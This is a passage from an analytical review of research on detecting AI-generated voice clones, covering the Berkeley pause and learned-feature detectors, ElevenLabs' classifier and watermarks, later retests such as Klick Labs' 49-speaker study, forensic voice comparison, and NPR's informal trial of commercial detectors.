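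Abdullah and colleagues reduced the average error rate to 12.77% by training a new detector to produce similar internal representations of a clip before and after compression. But on uncompressed recordings of public figures collected from the internet, the detector's error rate was 18.0%, compared with 8.3% for a version without this training.

### ElevenLabs' classifier

ElevenLabs had released its own detector by the time the Berkeley paper appeared. Users could upload a clip, and the detector would estimate whether the company's engine had made it. At launch, ElevenLabs said the detector was over 99% accurate on unmodified audio and over 90% accurate after compression or added reverberation, with lower accuracy after further processing.

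Barrington and colleagues tested ElevenLabs' own detector on 50 real clips and 50 ElevenLabs clips, all with added noise and AAC compression. It classified all 100 correctly. For comparison, they cite an average accuracy of 95.8% for their own detector, which uses learned features and a random forest. That figure closely matches their results on the whole degraded ElevenLabs test set (96.0% of synthetic clips and 95.4% of real ones classified correctly), so the two detectors apparently were not tested on the same clips. If anything, the difference favoured their own detector, since a quarter of its clips had no added noise or compression.

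A hundred clips is a small sample, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A detector with a true accuracy of 95.8% would classify all 100 correctly only about 1.4% of the time. The company's better result isn't surprising, because it could train its detector on as much of its own engine's output as it liked.

Barrington et al. also found that ElevenLabs' classifier failed to identify clips from Uberduck and WaveFake as synthetic, and they count this as an advantage of their own approach. Strictly speaking, "not made by ElevenLabs" is the right answer for an Uberduck clip, but a journalist or a bank might take it to mean that the voice is real.

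ElevenLabs' classifier did not keep its early accuracy. The company's later documentation, *AI speech classifier*, gives 99% precision and 80% recall for unmodified files, which means the tool is almost always right when it identifies a clip as ElevenLabs' work but misses one in five of the company's clips. ElevenLabs now calls it a legacy tool that works only on speech from older models. Its replacement looks for a watermark, and in June 2026 the company also adopted Google's SynthID watermark (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID*).

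Li and colleagues tested an ElevenLabs detector that they describe as part of a watermarking system, and they used ten clips for each kind and strength of corruption. The detector was robust overall and failed mostly when the audio was badly degraded, although one kind of edit defeated it at every strength they tried.

Laundering can also weaken watermarks. Wu and colleagues tested two research systems, Timbre and AudioSeal, neither of which is the ElevenLabs watermark. Both separated real from fake speech perfectly on unmodified clips. Over the 17 kinds of degradation, Timbre's equal error rate averaged 8.9% and AudioSeal's 24.3%, compared with 12.4% and 23.8% for the two passive detectors. Room echoes did not affect Timbre, but its error rate reached 17.6% with Gaussian noise. The better passive detector, which had been trained on similar noise, stayed below 2%.

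## Later tests by others and the work's reception

### The pause measures, retested on 49 people

The most direct response to the Berkeley paper came in March 2024 from Klick Labs in Toronto. In *Investigation of Deepfake Voice Detection Using Speech Pause Patterns*, Kulangareth, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) agreed that pauses could help expose a clone, but raised two objections to the multi-speaker test. First, it used only one engine and eleven synthetic voices. Second, Barrington and her colleagues had not split their clips by speaker, so the same voices were presumably in both the training and the test clips.

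The second objection is almost certainly correct for the synthetic clips, because a random split would put each of the eleven voices in both sets. It matters less for the real clips, which come from hundreds of people. The first objection is incomplete. Barrington and colleagues did test the pause measures on fakes of Linda Johnson's voice from two other sources, and the measures did barely better than chance, so the problem is worse than the critics suggested.

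For their own test, Kulangareth and colleagues recruited 49 adults with various accents. Each participant read three test paragraphs into a laptop, plus enough other material for up to three services (ElevenLabs, Podcastle and Descript) to clone their voice. The services then generated the same three paragraphs. This is a better-controlled comparison than TIMIT against ElevenLabs, because the clones match the real recordings in speaker and wording and were made from speech recorded on the same microphone.

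The Klick group left out amplitude, which depends on the microphone and on how close the speaker sits to it. They counted a gap between stretches of speech as a pause only if it lasted at least a tenth of a second, and they put gaps of half a second or more in a separate category. They also trimmed the silence from both ends of each recording. The Berkeley rule could count both the tiny gaps and the silence at the ends as pauses. The Klick group measured pauses per minute because a simple count rises with the length of the text.

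With these changes, real and cloned speech looked much more alike. On average, participants spoke for 87% of the recording and their clones for 89%, each with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The rough calculation that gave an error rate of about 18% for the Berkeley pause percentage gives about 40% here. Much of the Berkeley difference may therefore have come from very short gaps or from silence at the ends of clips, although the speakers, texts and engines also differed. The other differences were about as small. Participants made 11.7 short and 7.0 long pauses a minute, and their clones made 9.5 and 5.8.

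A classifier that combined all five measures did considerably better. The researchers cross-validated it on 127 recordings from 30 participants, training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until they had tested on every recording. They kept all of a participant's recordings, real and cloned, in the same fifth, so they never tested the classifier on a speaker used to train it. The best of five types of classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.81, correctly identifying 87% of clones and 75% of real recordings. On 257 further recordings, each with a new speaker, paragraph or engine, its overall accuracy was 0.79. The Berkeley pause and loudness measures had classified about 85% of the multi-speaker clips correctly.

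Pauses contain some information even about an unfamiliar speaker's voice, but the classifier misclassified 15 of the 75 real test recordings as fake. Its accuracy also depended on the text. It correctly classified 25 of 26 real recordings of new participants reading paragraphs from the training data, but only 16 of 22 when they read a new paragraph.

Kulangareth and colleagues consider their test on Descript, an engine the classifier had not trained on, a success because the classifier detected 46 of 53 clips. But those clips fall into groups of between two and 22, and 36 of them imitate people whose voices were in the training data. Only 11 were clones of new participants, and the classifier detected nine of these. It did worse on the two engines it had trained on, detecting 98 of 129 clips, so the pauses in Descript's clips may have been easier to recognise than those in the other engines'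 clips.

In *Pitch Imperfect*, Warren, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) tried six other hand-designed measures, based on pitch, small irregularities in the voice's vibration, and breathiness. On a public benchmark, ASVspoof 2021, their detector was 93% accurate but had an equal error rate of 24.7%. Both figures are possible if one kind of clip greatly outnumbers the other, because a detector can do badly on the rarer kind and still be right most of the time.

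Their better argument for such measures comes from a test of deliberate attacks. When they made tiny changes to fake clips to fool the neural network RawNet2, its accuracy fell by 99.3%, but the same clips hardly affected the pitch-based detector. This test is far more adversarial than the random hiss and compression in the Berkeley study. However, the changes were optimised against RawNet2, and an attacker who targeted the pitch measures might have more success.

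### Familiar voices and unfamiliar engines

The Klick group's objections to amplitude and pause counts don't apply to the learned features, which use neither. Their objections to the single engine and the eleven voices do apply, because Barrington and her colleagues tested all three sets of features on the same multi-speaker clips.

Speaker overlap is a more serious problem for the learned features than for the pause measures. The six measures of pauses and loudness contain little information about who is talking, but a classifier using TitaNet's embeddings could reach 0.0% error just by recognising the eleven voices. This criticism doesn't apply to the single-speaker results, which all use Johnson's voice.

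Research on other networks suggests the concern is realistic. *SNAP* (2026) reports that speaker identity dominates the embeddings of networks such as WavLM, and that detectors built on them often overfit to the speakers in their training data. It proposes finding the directions in the embedding space that vary with the speaker, removing them, and training a logistic regression on what is left. *AUDETER* (2025) found that detectors' performance varied substantially between voices even when the same engine produced them all.

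*Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (2026) proposes measuring how much a detector's score for a clip changes when the speaker's identity changes. A large change means the detector relies on who is speaking, while a small one suggests it relies on traces of synthesis. This test could show which of the two the Berkeley multi-speaker detector learned to rely on.

Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *TwinShift*, separated the effect of new speakers from that of new engines. They trained four general-purpose detectors on fakes from one engine, F5-TTS, and tested them on familiar and new speakers, using both F5-TTS and a second engine, HierSpeech++. The average equal error rates were:

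| | Familiar engine | New engine |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar speakers | 1.0% | 39.6% |
| New speakers | 5.2% | 54.8% |

New speakers alone added about four percentage points, while a new engine alone added almost 39. If the Berkeley detectors behaved similarly, the lack of a test on an unseen engine would weaken the evidence much more than the speaker overlap. But the four detectors that produced these figures don't use speaker embeddings, and they might depend less on the speaker and more on the engine than a TitaNet classifier does.

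In a larger experiment, Hong and colleagues trained the same detectors on ElevenLabs clips. The detectors' equal error rates were below 1% on other ElevenLabs clips, at most 14.5% on clips from two other engines, and between 22% and 72% on clips from three more. Hong and colleagues attribute such failures to the change of engine and speaker. But of the test sets from other engines, only the two easier ones took their real speech from the same collections as the ElevenLabs set, so the detectors may have failed partly because the real recordings had changed. A detector that learned what real speech sounds like from TIMIT could fail for the same reason.

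### Comparing a clip with the person's real voice

One way to avoid the problem of new engines is to train a detector without any fakes. In *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification*, Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) proposed comparing a suspect clip with genuine recordings of the supposed speaker and rejecting it if the voices don't match well enough. This method isn't tuned to any particular engine, so there are no familiar engines on which it would do better. Barrington and her colleagues cited the method's average equal error rate of 15.0% across three collections of recordings.

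In *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, Gerstner (2026), a researcher at the US National Security Agency, applied the same idea to TitaNet itself. Gerstner averaged the embeddings of a person's real recordings and measured how closely a new clip's embedding pointed in the same direction as that average. One test used internet clips of 58 celebrities and politicians, including fakes from unknown engines. Another used video-conference recordings of 46 people and fakes made with a modern voice-conversion system, which changes one person's speech into another's voice.

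Gerstner reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen real clip matches the person better than a randomly chosen fake. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TitaNet scored 0.91 on the celebrities, matching the best of four earlier systems, and 0.98 on the video-conference voices. If the match scores of real and fake clips follow bell curves of equal width, these AUCs correspond to equal error rates of about 17% and 7%.

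This supports the Berkeley approach, because it shows that TitaNet's embeddings of real and cloned speech differ even when nobody has trained a classifier on the engine. However, the error rates are well above the 0% to 4% that the Berkeley classifiers achieved on familiar engines. Some of the success may come from recording conditions, since a person's real clips can share a microphone or room that the fakes don't.

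Gerstner also found that unmodified TitaNet responds mainly to the sound of a voice and much less to how a person talks. When one person's speech drove a synthetic copy of another's voice, TitaNet matched the clip to the person whose voice was copied, not to the person speaking. Barrington and colleagues suggest that a single-speaker detector can learn speaking styles that a clone can't easily copy. The pause measures might capture some of that style, but TitaNet probably captures less than one would hope.

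Salvi, Negroni and colleagues (2025), in *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection*, also learned only from a person's real speech. In one test, they built a profile from 100 of Linda Johnson's recordings and compared it with fakes of her voice from 12 text-to-speech systems. The equal error rate was 21.3% for their standard version, which summarises a whole clip in one embedding, and 23.6% for a version that compares individual speech sounds. Logistic regression classifiers using the Berkeley learned features had error rates of 3.3% or less on each source of Johnson fakes, but each classifier had trained on fakes from the source it was tested on. Training on fakes may explain only part of this difference, because Salvi and colleagues also used a different network, wav2vec 2.0.

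Unlike TitaNet, the version based on speech sounds can explain its results by identifying the vowel or consonant that differs most from the person's usual pronunciation. It also ignores silence entirely. Noise affected it less than the standard version. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, its error rate rose by an average of 3.6 percentage points over four datasets, compared with 9.0 for the standard version. But it was less accurate on the short clips of ASVspoof 2019, with an error rate of 25.8% compared with 6.8%.

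### Forensic voice comparison

When a court asks whether a suspect made a recorded phone call, experts compare the call with known recordings of the suspect. A cloned voice can mislead them. Univaso and San Segundo (2025), in *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*, tested FORENSIA, a speaker-recognition system that forensic laboratories in Argentina use. Its equal error rate was 6% when all the recordings were genuine and 20% when it compared genuine recordings with clones.

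They then asked whether a spectral detector could screen out the clones first. They trained a random forest on averages of mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a standard summary of the shape of the sound spectrum. Its precision was 0.98 on 1,000 held-out clips from the same dataset, but fell to 0.50 on recordings from another dataset.

The second test had only 24 clips, too few for an accurate estimate but enough to show that the detector no longer worked. Univaso and San Segundo attribute the failure to the change of cloning method. However, the random forest correctly identified 11 of the 12 clones but also labelled 11 of the 12 real clips as cloned. The change in the real recordings therefore seems at least as important, as in the *TwinShift* results. The test is evidence about the kind of method Berkeley's spectral detector used, which also combined spectral statistics with a random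 forest, but it did not include that detector.

Univaso and San Segundo also tested a commercial detector from Hive. It gave one ElevenLabs clone a 100% probability of being fake on a clean recording, but only 5% after they added babble from other voices at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. White noise at the same level lowered the probability only to 98%. The Berkeley robustness test used only this kind of steady, hiss-like noise, so it may have missed a more damaging type.

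Hive also failed on recordings with clipping, the distortion that occurs when a sound is too loud for the equipment. Its estimate fell to 52% with moderate clipping and to zero with severe clipping. Each of these trials used a single cloned sentence, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

### What the Berkeley group did next

Barrington, Cooper and Farid later studied how well people can recognise clones (*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, 2024). They recruited 604 listeners online and split them between two experiments. In one, 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real. They correctly judged 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. In the other, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the speaker was the same. They accepted a clone as the person it imitated about 80% of the time.

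The second experiment also included pairs of different people who sounded alike. The researchers used TitaNet to match each speaker with the person whose voice had the most similar embedding. Listeners still typically judged only about 11% of these pairs to be the same person.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid cite the 2023 paper when they write that modern forensic techniques are better than people at distinguishing certain characteristics of real and AI-generated voices. They did not run a detector on the clips their listeners heard, so the comparison uses results from different recordings. The listeners missed ElevenLabs clones about 39% of the time, while the Berkeley classifiers almost never missed one on clean recordings. But the classifiers had been trained on thousands of ElevenLabs clips of Johnson, or hundreds of clips in the multi-speaker case, whereas the listeners had heard two examples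 of fakes.

The recordings from the listening study would make a much better multi-speaker test than the 2023 recordings. They include 220 people, each with a clone that repeats their own words, and the researchers removed the silence at both ends of each recording. A detector trained on some of these people and tested on the others could not succeed by memorising voices, as it might with the eleven in the 2023 recordings.

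The study, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, concludes that better detection technology will become essential. Farid has a declared financial interest in that conclusion because he is co-founder and chief science officer of GetReal Labs, which develops ways to detect AI-generated content. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) cite the study in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*.

In the same study, the authors are cautious about how much forensic tools can help someone answering the phone. Most of these tools examine a recording after the call, and one that monitored live calls would raise privacy concerns and need to be extremely accurate to avoid false alarms. The authors suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions, because listeners did better with longer and unscripted speech.

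### Public advice and commercial detectors

UC Berkeley's news story about the 2023 project said that it "will make it easy to determine the authenticity of an audio clip". Barrington was more careful when she spoke to National Public Radio in April 2024 for *Using AI to detect AI-generated deepfakes can work for audio*. She called it "hugely misleading" to offer people a browser plug-in that just answers yes or no. She also warned that calling a genuine political recording fake can destroy trust, and that accepting a fake lets anyone put words in a politician's mouth.

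Barrington thought that specific algorithms could detect fakes of world leaders such as President Biden, whose voices are well documented, but that this would not work for less well-known people. Her view matches the original plan for single-speaker detectors. It is more pessimistic than the university's story, in which she hoped for a system for the general public.

NPR's experiment supports her caution. Its journalists submitted 84 clips of three reporters to three commercial detectors. About half came from real broadcasts, and the rest were clones of the same reporters saying the same words, made with the PlayHT engine. Pindrop Security's tool got all but three right. The tool from AI or Not got about half wrong, mostly by missing clones. After NPR told AI or Not which engine it had used, the company released an update that caught most of the clones but labeled more real voices as fake.

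The third tool, AI Voice Detector, had an error count that depended heavily on the threshold. It originally labeled any clip scoring at least 60% as fake, and it got 20 of the 84 clips wrong. After an interview with NPR, the company began calling scores between 20% and 80% "inconclusive". The tool then got only five clips wrong but gave no verdict on 32, although most of the underlying scores had not changed. NPR acknowledges that the experiment was small and informal, and it involved only three voices and one engine.

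### Citations and code

The paper has had a modest reception, with 16 citations by March 2026 according to Crossref, which registers scholarly publications and the references between them. At least one is by Barrington and Farid, in the listening study. The Klick Labs researchers made more substantial use of the work by adapting its pause measures.

Barrington and colleagues released their code on GitHub, so others could run the missing tests on new speakers and engines. The Klick group wrote their own analysis instead, and Gerstner worked directly with TitaNet, which Nvidia distributes separately. The reuse documented so far is in research, and the citation count can't show whether an investigator has ever applied the detectors to a disputed recording.
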